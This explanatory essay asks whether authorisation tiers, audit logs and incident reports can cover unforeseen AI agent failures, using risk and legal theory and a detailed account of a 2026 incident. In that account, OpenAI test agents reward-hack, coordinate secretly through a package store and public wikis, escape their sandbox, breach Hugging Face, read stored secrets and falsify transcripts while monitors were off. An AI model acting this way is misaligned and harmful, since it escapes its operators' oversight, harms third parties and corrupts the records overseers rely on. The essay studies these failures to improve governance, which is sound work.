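# Can authorisation tiers, audit logs and incident reports protect against AI agent risks nobody has identified?

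## The three tools and the meaning of an unidentified risk

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that works through a task over many steps using software tools such as a web browser, a code runner or a payment service. Companies that deploy agents, and the governments that regulate those companies, rely largely on three tools to control agents: authorisation tiers, which limit the actions an agent may take without approval; audit logs, which record what it did; and rules that require incident reports when something goes wrong. These tools are easiest to use when somebody has already described the failure. Agents can also fail in ways nobody has described, and it is much less clear what the tools can do then.

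Agents grew out of language models, the systems behind chatbots, which produce text on request. *Governing AI Agents*, by the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2025), compares language models to copilots and agents to autopilots, because the user sets an open-ended goal and the agent plans and carries out the work with little supervision. OpenAI released its first agent, Operator, in January 2025. It could order groceries and book flights by typing, clicking and scrolling in a browser, much as a person does. OpenAI's *A business leader's guide to working with agents* describes an agent as a model that decides what to do next, the tools it acts through, and "guardrails", the rules that keep its actions in line with what people want.

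The rules are the hard part, because a goal never specifies everything. Kolt imagines a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, starting from $100,000. The instruction doesn't specify whether the agent may use any platform, when it must check with the user, or whether it can delegate part of the work to another agent, but the agent will have to act anyway.

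### One refund from start to finish

A simpler task shows where each of the three governance tools acts. Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. A customer writes that a pair of shoes arrived damaged. The agent reads the message, looks up the order, checks the returns policy, decides to give a refund, tells the payment service to send the money, and replies to the customer.

Tiered authorisation acts before the money moves. It sorts an agent's possible actions into those that are allowed outright, those that need approval and those that are forbidden. The shop might let the agent refund up to $100 by itself, hold anything larger until an employee approves it, and forbid payments to any card other than the one the customer used. OpenAI recommends a similar approach to developers in *A practical guide to building agents*. According to *OpenAI Agent Design Patterns*, a summary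 of that guide, developers should rate each software tool as low, medium or high risk based on whether its effects are reversible, how much access it gives and how much money is at stake. The agent then pauses before a high-risk step, such as a large refund. BABL AI's *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows* adds that OpenAI wants developers to plan for human intervention, especially early in deployment, and to have the agent hand over to a person when it runs into errors or the stakes are high.

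An audit log records the agent's actions, inputs and outputs during the task, with time stamps, and the shop keeps it for later inspection. Here it would include the customer's message, the order the agent looked up, the amount it paid and the reply it sent. The log doesn't stop any action on its own, so a person or another program has to read it with a question in mind.

Incident reporting happens after harm has occurred. Suppose the agent has paid out on thousands of invented complaints from a ring of fraudsters. The shop may then have to tell a regulator, depending on the reporting threshold, the legal definition of an event that a company must report. Unlike the shop's own rules and records, a report can alert other shops that run the same agent.

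These tools are best suited to failure modes, which are describable ways a system can go wrong, such as paying the same refund twice or accepting a doctored photograph as proof of damage. The shop can write a rule against either, search its log for cases, and name it in an incident report.

*Preventing agentic AI drift* (Amla, 2026) describes a failure that probably nobody had listed as a risk. A customer service agent began approving refunds against company policy after a customer talked it into one refund and then left a glowing public review. Nobody had hacked the agent; it had learned to associate refunds with praise, and it granted them more freely to everyone. Amla is an executive at Kyndryl, an IT services company that sells controls of this kind, so the story illustrates the problem but isn't evidence of how often such failures happen. It also assumes that the agent retains something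 from one customer to the next, through a stored memory or further training, which many agents do not.

The example still works well as an illustration. If the policy existed only as an instruction to the agent, and each refund stayed under the $100 limit, no refund would have triggered the approval step. The log would contain every bad refund, but each would look much like a good one, and the problem would show only in the refund rate over several weeks, if anybody thought to plot it. Nobody could file an incident report until someone noticed the loss, and even then it would be unclear whether a company has to report overpaying its own customers.

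### Acting before harm and acting after it

Lawyers and economists call an instrument *ex ante* if it acts before a harm occurs and *ex post* if it acts afterwards. Tiered authorisation is ex ante and incident reporting is ex post. Audit logging does not fit neatly into either category, because the shop must decide in advance what to record, the log fills up while the agent works, and it is mostly useful afterwards.

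Real regulation mixes the two, and the European Union's AI Act is the best-known case. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) describes the Act's sequence for systems it classes as high-risk. Before the system goes on the market, the provider has to pass a conformity assessment, enter the system in an EU database and sign a declaration. Afterwards, authorities watch the market, and the organisations that deploy the system monitor it and report serious incidents. If the system changes substantially, it must be assessed again.

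The ex ante half of this depends heavily on foresight. It obliges providers to identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to estimate their likelihood, both in intended use and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". A provider can only estimate the likelihood of a risk it has thought of. The ex post half requires less foresight, but it applies only after something has happened, which is tolerable for a mistaken refund and much less so for irreversible harm. The halves also support each other, since companies can add a failure that one of them reports this year to their risk assessments next year.

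### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

The standard vocabulary for risks nobody has thought of began with the American economist Frank Knight, who split the everyday word "risk" in two in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He kept *risk* for the measurable kind, where people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar cases, and used *uncertainty* for the unmeasurable kind, where the situation is so nearly unique that no such group exists. Knight used this distinction to explain why businesses make profits even though perfect competition should push prices down to costs.

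A risk can be measured by calculation, as with dice, or with statistics, as with house fires. An insurer cannot tell which houses will burn but knows roughly how many will, so pooling thousands of houses turns a disaster for one owner into a regular cost. Knight even said that such a measurable uncertainty is in effect no uncertainty at all. He contrasted it with a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory. The manufacturer can make an estimate, and even judge how good it is, but has no record of sufficiently similar decisions to check it against. Knight admitted that the line between the two is blurred, because nothing is wholly unique and one can always group cases by being loose enough about what counts as similar.

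Even in the factory case, we know the possible outcomes (the extension pays off to some degree, or it does not) but not how likely each one is. Knight did recognise that some events fall outside this description, but he gives them only one sentence, which mentions occurrences "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they can hardly be called errors of judgement.

Later writers called that remainder *ignorance*. The European Environment Agency's 2001 report *Late lessons from early warnings*, which reviewed a century of hazards from asbestos to mad cow disease, defined ignorance as the condition in which some of the possibilities are unknown. *Back to WHAT?*, an article on research ethics in the Covid-19 pandemic, uses the term even when people know some of the possible outcomes, but not all. The table compares the three states, with the Agency's dated examples and a made-up counterpart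 from the refund desk.

| State of knowledge | What people know | Example from the European Environment Agency | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | The outcomes and their probabilities | Asbestos as a cause of lung disease and cancer, from 1965 | Staff check a random sample each month and find 1% of refunds mistaken |
| Uncertainty | The outcomes but not their probabilities | Antibiotics in animal feed and resistance in humans, from 1969 | The shop knows that doctored photographs can fool the agent, but has no figures on how often |
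| Ignorance | Not all of the outcomes | CFCs and the ozone layer, before 1974 | Something that nobody at the shop has imagined |

The three words describe what people know at a given time, so a hazard can move from one row to another as soon as somebody learns more about it, even if the hazard itself has not changed. For example, the European Environment Agency lists mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, under ignorance until 1959 and under risk from 1965.

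The Agency also matches each state with a kind of action. A risk calls for preventive measures, and so does an uncertainty, even before the probabilities are known. Ignorance calls for less direct measures, such as long-term monitoring, or judging a new chemical by general properties like its persistence in the environment, which chemists can measure before they know of any particular damage. OpenAI's advice to rate an agent's tools by whether their effects are reversible also relies on a general property, though OpenAI may not have intended the parallel.

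### Unidentified by whom?

Ignorance always belongs to somebody. A possible harm may be a mystery to the shop and a commonplace to the company that built the agent. For agents, then, an unidentified risk is best understood as a possible harm whose path has not been described by those responsible for preventing it. That definition takes in three rather different situations, which the risk researcher Terje Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, separates because they call for different measures. (A "black swan", in this literature, is an extreme event that comes as a surprise given what one knew and believed.)

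Some risks are **unknown to everyone**. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were inert under normal conditions and less hazardous in the ordinary sense than the substances they replaced. The possibility of an ozone hole had not occurred to anyone until 1974, when scientists proposed a mechanism by which the ozone layer could be depleted. People can also wrongly believe they have ruled a risk out. According to the Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Black Swans* (2017), engineers accepted until about 1960 that natural gas could not explode in the open air. Their experiments seemed to confirm this, but had used too little gas. Trials with larger quantities showed that all hydrocarbon gases can do so.

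**Known to someone, but not to those in charge.** Evidence that benzene damages health began to build up in the 19th century, but nobody collated it. The European Environment Agency calls this "institutional ignorance", in contrast to the "societal ignorance" of the CFC case, and found it in most of the histories it studied. Institutional ignorance is easier to cure because the information already exists and has to reach the people who make the decision. Amla's refund story is now in this position. Anyone can read it, but a shop that hasn't is no better protected than before.

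**Some risks are known as a type but not expected in a particular place or at a particular severity.** Every offshore drilling company knows about blowouts, in which oil and gas escape from a well out of control, but the combination of failures on the Deepwater Horizon rig in 2010 took people by surprise. According to an account relayed by the Norwegian Oil and Gas Association, people misjudged the results of pressure tests and missed fluid entering the well although the log data showed it. The system for diverting gas then failed to divert it, and the valve that should have cut and sealed the well did not seal. Aven's version of this category is a little narrower, covering events that analysts had considered and judged too improbable to bother with. Shops budget for a refund agent that makes one mistake in a hundred, but they may well not have budgeted for one that repeats that mistake ten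 thousand times in one night because a fraudster has automated the complaints.

Some rare events are identified risks. Offshore engineers can calculate how often a wave of a given height will come, and they build to a standard knowing that some wave could exceed it. Such a wave is a risk in Knight's sense because its probability, though small, can be calculated.

Which of the three situations applies depends on whose knowledge is being considered. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association frames this as the question "unthinkable for whom" and gives the example of a man who drinks from a container that normally holds water but this time holds poison. If he never considered the possibility, he lacked knowledge that many other people had. If an analyst had listed the poison but ruled it out on physical grounds, the type of event was known but not expected.

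This is also a reason to be wary when a company calls an accident unforeseeable. Thekdi and Aven (2023), in *Risk science applied to major risk events in history*, observe that many events with that label appear, in hindsight, to have been foreseeable. Although hindsight makes almost any event look foreseeable, a company that uses the label is still claiming that nobody could have known about the risk, which is much harder to show than that the company itself did not know.

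### The strong claim and the weak claim

This leads to two claims about the three tools, and the tools are not enough under either. The strong claim is that tiered authorisation, audit logs and incident reports cover only known failure modes. The weak claim is that they also cover unknown ones, but only partly. "Strong" and "weak" refer to how severe the claimed limit on the tools is.

A tool might "cover" a risk by preventing a failure, limiting the damage, or alerting someone early enough to be useful. A log that reveals a new kind of failure a month later has not prevented it, but has arguably still helped. If all of these count as cover, one clear case of a tool helping against a failure that nobody had described would refute the strong claim. The obvious place to look for such a case is the agent incidents of 2026, especially the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

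The weak claim, that the tools "partly" protect against such risks, is by contrast easy to satisfy, but it means little until somebody specifies which tool helps, how much, and against which kind of unidentified risk. A shop that suffers a failure its competitors reported last year needed better access to reports. If the failure is new everywhere, there was no report to read, and any protection must have come from rules and records the shop set up for other reasons.

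## The 2026 Hugging Face breach as a test of all three tools

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers without being told to. OpenAI limited what the agents could reach, kept records of what they did and had staff on call for incidents, so the breach tested some version of all three tools. OpenAI employees had seen the first warning signs about six weeks earlier.

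The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and use security flaws in software. OpenAI described the arrangements in a technical report on August 26. It meant each agent to work alone in a test environment isolated from the internet and other systems. The agents could install software from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran on its own machines. OpenAI ran the models without the safeguards that block dangerous cyber work in its public products, because it wanted to measure everything they could do. The two models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, and a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The research model did most of the damage.

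Part of what followed was reward hacking, in which a model under test finds a shortcut to a good score. This is common, and OpenAI had published work on it a decade earlier. ExploitGym also made it more likely, because it included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have no solution. OpenAI trains its models to work together when it gives them a tool for doing so, but it did not expect agents in separate runs to cooperate through shared software, and nobody was looking for cooperation there.

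### Messages in May

The messages began during training, before the test. On May 12 an agent that needed a missing file left a note in Artifactory asking whether another agent had it. Other agents found the notes and added their own, until they were using the store as a message board.

The agents did this using only the access that OpenAI had given them for installing packages. Writing to the store was in effect in the tier of actions allowed outright, although nobody had decided that agents could use it to talk to each other. Tiers sort actions, and an action can serve a purpose that the person who sorted it never considered.

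OpenAI had, however, forbidden internet access in many of these runs. By May 26 some agents had got around the ban. At about that time an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found instances of disallowed internet access. The ban had not stopped these agents, but it allowed staff to recognise the internet access as a violation.

From then on, the message board was no longer an unknown risk for OpenAI as a whole. Someone knew about it, but the people in charge of responding to incidents did not. The European Environment Agency called this condition institutional ignorance in the case of benzene. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's summary accompanying the technical report, conceded that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The technical report has "could" in place of "should". Both versions add that this is clear in hindsight.

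### The alert of June 27

On June 26, agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day, a security monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

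This alert is good evidence against the strong claim that the three tools cover only known failure modes. The monitoring tool checked for a general sign of intrusion, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone had set it up to find agents leaving each other notes. It still led people to the message board two weeks before the breach. If early warning counts as cover, records can cover a failure that nobody has described, provided that a program checks them for sufficiently general signs of trouble.

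The warning achieved nothing because the people who received it let the run continue. OpenAI's report gives no reason for their advice. Plausibly, because ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, signs of an attack may have looked like the test working as intended. If so, the staff misread accurate information, as the crew of the Deepwater Horizon misread their pressure tests. More logging would not have helped on June 27, but a rule about who may let a suspicious run continue, and on what grounds, might have.

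### The repairs of early July

Heavy agent traffic brought Artifactory down late on July 4. Responders investigating the next day found that someone or something had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the routes it had found and brought a rebuilt version online on July 6. The rebuild also happened to wipe the message board. Testing resumed on July 7, and OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

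The fix addressed a known software flaw. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt store failed on July 6. Shortly after midnight UTC on July 8, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker had known about. Any security engineer, however, would have expected some undiscovered flaws to exist.

The larger gap was in what the repair team knew. OpenAI says the message board and its significance "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detection and response at that time, although an internal team had seen the board in May and the on-call staff had seen it eight days before the repairs began. If the leaders had known about it, they would have had reason to ask why agents kept probing the store and whether the agents would start again, questions they could not answer with a patch.

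OpenAI shared information about the software flaw much more effectively. It reported the flaw on July 6 to JFrog, which makes Artifactory, one day after opening the investigation. Security teams have an established procedure for reporting flaws to vendors. OpenAI seems to have had no equally clear procedure for agents that start a correspondence, and it later wrote that such behaviour doesn't always "fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories".

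### The breach and its discovery

By the evening of July 8, the agents had a new message board. About 1,200 agents used it over the next five days to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, conducted this outside inquiry with Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

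Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. OpenAI had identified cheating as a risk, but not cheating on this scale that harmed another company.

By this point, OpenAI's access limits no longer constrained the agents, but its records were excellent. The models wrote out their reasoning as they worked, and OpenAI stored it. One agent noted that it was attacking a third party, "potentially outside intended scope", and carried on. Others declined to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical". OpenAI already had monitors, programs that read this kind of reasoning and flag trouble, but did not run them on these tests. As a result, the log contained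 a plain statement of the problem that nobody read for days.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and disclosed it on July 16. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reports that the company suspected an AI agent acting on its own but didn't yet know whose it was. Hugging Face could contain the intruder without knowing where it came from. An intrusion was a familiar type of harm to the company, although this one came from an unfamiliar source.

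The public report at first changed little at OpenAI. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's own alert came on July 19, and only because agents had by then started targeting its internal systems, in activity that played no part in the Hugging Face breach. If the agents had stopped on July 13, OpenAI would not have received that alert.

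The monitoring tool raised the alarm at 12:03 Universal Time, and responders began stopping the test runs about five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors.

On July 20, OpenAI's investigators connected the two companies' records when they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials, and its own evidence included OpenAI's server name. OpenAI told the public on July 21, although California later found that the event was not reportable. The incident report helped by giving investigators something to compare their logs with, but this came a week after the harm was done.

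### Safeguards that were switched off

OpenAI argues that the protections in its commercial products would have detected the incident. It later ran several of them on the records, and some of the results are stronger evidence than others.

The classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous cyber requests, would have flagged the models' ExploitGym answers as unsafe. ExploitGym asks for attacks on software, so the classifiers would presumably have flagged honest attempts too, which is why OpenAI had turned them off. They could have prevented the incident by blocking the test, but that is little evidence of whether they can recognise an unfamiliar failure.

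OpenAI's production review system, auto-review, is more relevant. A second model examines any action that needs elevated permissions before the agent carries it out, and can block it or ask the user. This is tiered authorisation with a model doing the approving. The reviewer judges each action as it comes, so nobody has to list the bad ones in advance. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested. OpenAI doesn't say how many harmless actions it would also have flagged. If it flagged most of those too, users would soon ignore it or switch it off.

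OpenAI also measured how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's public products. As a crude estimate, a hundredfold reduction would leave about seven of the 700 attackers. Seven agents might never have developed the collective effort that the attack required, but a single agent started the main message board.

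OpenAI's boldest claim is that the system it had deployed by late August to monitor its models' reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. But by then OpenAI had used its investigation to make its monitors better at spotting the behaviour that occurred, so the result doesn't show what an untuned monitor would have caught in early July. An untuned monitor might have caught a good deal, since the agents were so explicit about what they were doing. But OpenAI's staff had already received one alert two weeks before the breach, and a second would have helped only if somebody had acted on it.

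### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's remedies partly acknowledge this. On June 27 the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it, but for the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is close to default denial, the rule that anything not expressly permitted is refused. The weak point is what counts as a false alarm, because staff who believe that a hacking test is working as intended could still dismiss a warning within the half hour.

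Some of the other changes address the failure OpenAI now knows about. The company is drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between runs. It is also training models to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. These measures should make a repeat less likely, and they show how an unidentified risk becomes an identified one.

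A few of the changes depend less on knowing what will happen next:

- OpenAI is rebuilding its test environments on the assumption that any single component may fail, including through a flaw nobody has found yet, and is placing independent barriers behind each one.
- Monitors must read the reasoning of all models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or in tests.
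- Responders are getting tools to halt whole classes of tests at once, and clearer rules will settle who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. The restart of July 7 is an obvious case for the latter.

OpenAI also shut down the research model, paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in late August was still holding back its largest planned training run. The company warned that future incidents "may not resemble this one".

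### The outside inquiry and its limits

Most of the account so far, including the decision of June 27 and the claims about what would have caught the agents, relies on OpenAI's own statements, which the outside inquiry couldn't check. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The agreed period ran from June 26 to July 13, but nearly all the agent transcripts they read dated from July 7 or later. They saw only one transcript from before the rebuild.

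Seven agreed questions set the scope, including which models took part, how they collaborated and whether they hid their actions. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies, and how the behaviour arose in training. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication. METR thought the disabled classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but noted that it had not been asked to assess this.

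OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the general terms of the engagement. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where it notes otherwise in the report. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. METR also acknowledges that it knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of its drafting decisions, though it stands by its findings.

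The records were incomplete and partly falsified. METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board for July 7 to July 13. Agents had falsified entries in more than 7% of the transcripts. These were all small experiments that were easy to spot, but METR could not rule out better-hidden changes. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They found that these agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying.

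The inquiry still corrected OpenAI's first account of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. In its first disclosure, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had broken in to obtain the test solutions. METR found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of setting up their message board. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing. A company that read only the July disclosure might have secured its answer keys and assumed that this was enough to prevent a similar attack.

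Investigators with legal powers may still learn more. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August. It also reports that Meta and Anthropic have since disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing too. Anthropic made its disclosure after reviewing its own records.

METR's terms also excluded the question of whether the breach was part of a wider pattern, and in September other researchers found signs that it was. OpenAI agents working on web research tasks had been leaving each other answers on public wikis, mainly a dormant German one about programming. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, dates the evidence from May 11 to July 2, almost the same weeks as the missed warnings. Fortune (2026) reports that these agents were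 probably a separate group from the Hugging Face attackers. They had permission to use the web.

Reuters, which Willison quotes, reported that OpenAI officials had known about the German wiki for weeks without disclosing it, and that some people inside the company had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged one. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that by September 10 volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, much of it unconfirmed, and that OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. A human moderator of that wiki had come across the agents' messages on June 2, more than five weeks before the Hugging Face breach, and deleted them as spam.

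## The argument that rules cover only foreseen failures

The moderator who deleted the agents' messages from the German wiki did not need a rule about AI agents. The ordinary rule against spam was enough, although the people who wrote it were presumably thinking of advertisements. Deleting the messages did nothing to warn OpenAI, so this was a modest success, but it is awkward for a common argument about the limits of regulation:

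1. A rule must describe what it governs.
2. Nobody can list all the ways in which an AI agent might fail.
3. So some failures fall outside every rule.

The first premise is hard to deny, because a rule must describe something before anyone can obey or enforce it. The second is nearly as hard to deny. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) trace the difficulty to the agent's "solution autonomy", meaning that the user sets the goal but the agent chooses the means and can change them along the way.

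The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a short description can cover unlimited cases. "Any payment over $100" covers payments that nobody has imagined, and "any harm to a customer", as written, covers every way of harming one. Most people would still accept the conclusion, since rules do leave gaps in practice, but it amounts only to the weak claim that the tools partly protect against unidentified risks.

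The strong claim, that rules cover only known failure modes, assumes that a rule covers a failure only if it describes the failure's cause. If that were true, the claim would follow, since nobody can describe the cause of a failure that nobody has thought of. The spam rule shows that the assumption is false. It is easy to believe because engineers often find a cause and write a rule against it. OpenAI's team did so with Artifactory in early July, and the repair held for about two days.

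### What a rule can refer to

Besides causes, a rule can refer to actions, outcomes, or departures from normal behaviour. The table gives an example of each from the refund desk.

| The rule refers to | Example | What the shop must know beforehand | What gets past the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cause | Reject complaints that come with a doctored photograph | That fraudsters doctor photographs | Every other trick |
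| An action | An employee approves any refund over $100 | Which actions can do serious damage | Damage done through small refunds or other tools |
| An outcome | No customer may get back more than they paid | Which results are bad | Bad results of a kind the shop did not name |
| A departure from normal | Alert staff if refunds double from one week to the next | What a normal week looks like | Slow changes, and anything the shop does not measure |

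Only a rule about causes requires the shop to know how the failure will happen. The other rules also require some knowledge, but the shop is more likely to have it.

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine for a month. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), Claude sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave employees steep discounts when they asked. A later version, installed at the *Wall Street Journal*, lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Gardhouse and her co-authors argue that the researchers could not have anticipated the creative methods customers used to derail the agent.

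That is probably true of the methods, but a rule against selling anything below cost would have stopped both the cubes and the free console, whatever conversation had led to them. Because such a rule ignores the reason for a low price, it would also have stopped an ordinary clearance sale. A rule requiring staff to approve any new kind of product would have flagged the fish. Neither rule would have helped when Claude proposed to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, and then tried to contact Anthropic's security team on learning that it was a computer program. It is hard to think of a rule that a shop would already have had for that.

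Rules about departures from normal behaviour come closest to catching the truly unexpected. The alert of June 27 was of this type, and so would be a plot of the refund rate in Amla's story. These rules are particularly bad at catching gradual change. If the refund rate rises by 3% a week, it will more than quadruple in a year, but a rule that flags a doubling from one week to the next will never trigger. Somebody also has to decide what to measure. A shop that tracks only refunds will not notice that its agent has started insulting customers. The first premise of the argument therefore still holds if it requires a rule to describe only something that the failure changes, rather than the failure itself.

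### Twenty tools and ten steps

A few rules can cover a great many of the tool sequences open to an agent and still leave a great many uncovered. An agent that has 20 tools and uses one at each of 10 steps has 20^10, or about 10^13, possible sequences. Reading one per second would take more than 300,000 years, so nobody is going to sort them all into safe and unsafe.

Now suppose a person must approve every use of three of the tools, say the ones that send money, delete records and write to outside addresses. A sequence avoids this check only if all ten steps use the other 17 tools. About 80% of sequences therefore meet the check at least once, without anyone having to list a single failure. The ones that meet no check number 17^10, or about two trillion, which is just under 20% of the total.

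The 80% is the share of possible tool sequences that meet the check, not the chance of catching a failure. It gives every sequence equal weight, as if the agent chose at random among its 20 tools at each step, but real agents use some tools more than others. A refund agent may send money in most of its tasks, and would then meet the check in most of them. A research agent that uses any of the three tools in only one step out of a hundred would meet the check in about 10% of ten-step tasks (1 − 0.99^10, if steps are independent).

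Harm is also not spread evenly over the sequences. Most of the ten trillion are pointless, such as looking up the same order ten times, and the shop chose its three tools because it expected the damage to be concentrated there. It may have chosen badly. The agents that OpenAI was testing began with a package store, which few people would have put among the three. An agent may also look for another way when a check blocks it, which would make harmful sequences more common among the unchecked ones. The same sequence of tools can be harmless or ruinous depending on what the agent types into them. A person who checks an action may also approve it, as OpenAI's on-call staff in effect approved the run on June 27.

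When a task grows to 50 steps, the share of sequences that avoid the three tools falls to about 0.03%, but their number rises to roughly 3 × 10^61. Someone could quote the percentage to reassure the public or the number to alarm it, but neither is a good measure of how dangerous the agent is. The example shows only that a rule can cover many failures even when it is impossible to list them, without necessarily covering all of them.

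### Stolen electricity and incomplete law

Lawmakers had this problem long before AI agents existed. Pistor and Xu (2003), in *Incomplete law*, call a law complete if it specifies all potentially harmful actions without ambiguity, so that a court can apply it literally once it has the evidence. They argue that no general law can meet this standard, because a law has to apply to many people over a long time and lawmakers cannot foresee every case that will arise.

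Pistor, a legal scholar, and Xu, an economist, distinguish two ways laws fall short. Some laws list forbidden actions but miss a few. Others name an outcome, such as damage to property, without specifying which actions count as causing it.

Their example of a law that lists actions is theft law. When electricity arrived, some Germans connected their homes to the power lines without paying. German law defined theft as taking a thing that belongs to someone else. In the late 19th century, the country's supreme court decided that electricity was not a thing and acquitted the defendants. The judges could have stretched the definition, but that would have meant punishing people for something the law had not forbidden when they did it. The legislature added a new offence in 1900. English and American courts asked instead whether electricity was something a person could appropriate, and New York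 later created an offence of "theft of services", broad enough to cover fare-dodging and tapped power lines. This moved New York's law some way from listing actions towards naming an outcome.

Everyone could see that the power thieves were doing something wrong, and the definition of theft had worked well until the technology changed. AI regulators have already faced a similar problem. The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act covers content that users generate, upload or share on a service. Reed and his co-authors report that Ofcom, which enforces the Act, could investigate whether the social network X had protected its users from illegal AI-generated images, but could not investigate the creation of such images by the standalone service of Grok, an AI model.

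Tort law, under which people sue for harm done to them, can cover a failure that nobody had described, contrary to the strong claim. The German civil code, for example, makes anyone who intentionally or negligently injures another person's life, body, health, freedom or property liable for the damage, without listing the actions that might do so. But nobody can apply such a law literally, so someone has to decide what it means in a new case, a power that Pistor and Xu call residual lawmaking. When courts hold this power, they must wait for somebody to bring a case, and by then the harm has usually happened.

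Much of *Incomplete law* is about who should have the power instead. Pistor and Xu favour regulators over courts when the dangerous actions can be standardised and the harm may spread to many people. Their main example is financial markets, where courts could not keep up with new ways of cheating investors. They favour courts when neither condition holds. Nobody has managed to list all the ways a company director can betray the shareholders, and most of the damage stays within the company, so legislatures have largely left the matter to judges.

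Agents fit neatly into neither category. Calls to a payment service or a mail server are easy to standardise, but the judgement behind them is as varied as a director's. The harm may stay with the shop that runs the agent or reach a stranger, as it reached Hugging Face. Under Pistor and Xu's reasoning, a regulator should probably have some say over what powerful agents can connect to, while courts can deal with an agent that only makes bad bargains for its owner. Their analysis assumes that legislatures, courts and regulators all want what is best for society, so it leaves out the possibility of an industry capturing its regulator, which matters when a few companies hold most of the expertise.

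Pistor and Xu's theory supports the weak claim. If law is always incomplete, rules for agents will be too, however much effort goes into them. But the theory does not support the strong claim, because Pistor and Xu treat laws that name outcomes as an ordinary part of every legal system.

### When a rule gets its content

Lawyers draw a related distinction between rules and standards. A rule in this narrower sense, such as "refund no more than $100 without approval", has its content set before anyone acts. A standard, such as "refund what a sensible employee would refund", gets much of its content afterwards, when somebody judges what was done.

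*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of rules and standards. Rules usually cost more to write, while standards cost more to use, both for people deciding how to act and for the court that later judges them. Where people can find out cheaply what a rule requires, they are more likely to conform to it than to a standard whose content is decided only after they act. Kaplow treats a law's level of detail as a separate matter, because a rule can be as simple as a flat limit of $100.

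In legal terms, the flat limit is both overinclusive and underinclusive, because it holds up an honest refund of $120 and lets through a fraudulent one of $90. A standard avoids both mistakes if the person who applies it has the facts. This makes standards attractive for unidentified risks, because whoever judges the case afterwards knows what went wrong and didn't need to predict it. Kaplow's analysis also favours a standard here. Writing a rule takes work once and saves a little each time someone uses it, so a failure that has never happened, and may happen only once, is a poor candidate for a rule of its own. Once the failure has happened and looks likely to recur, a rule may be worth writing, as with OpenAI's new list of behaviours that staff must escalate.

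The drawback of judging people after an event is that it protects nobody from that event. The prospect of being judged can only make people more careful beforehand, and they have to guess what standard they will have to meet.

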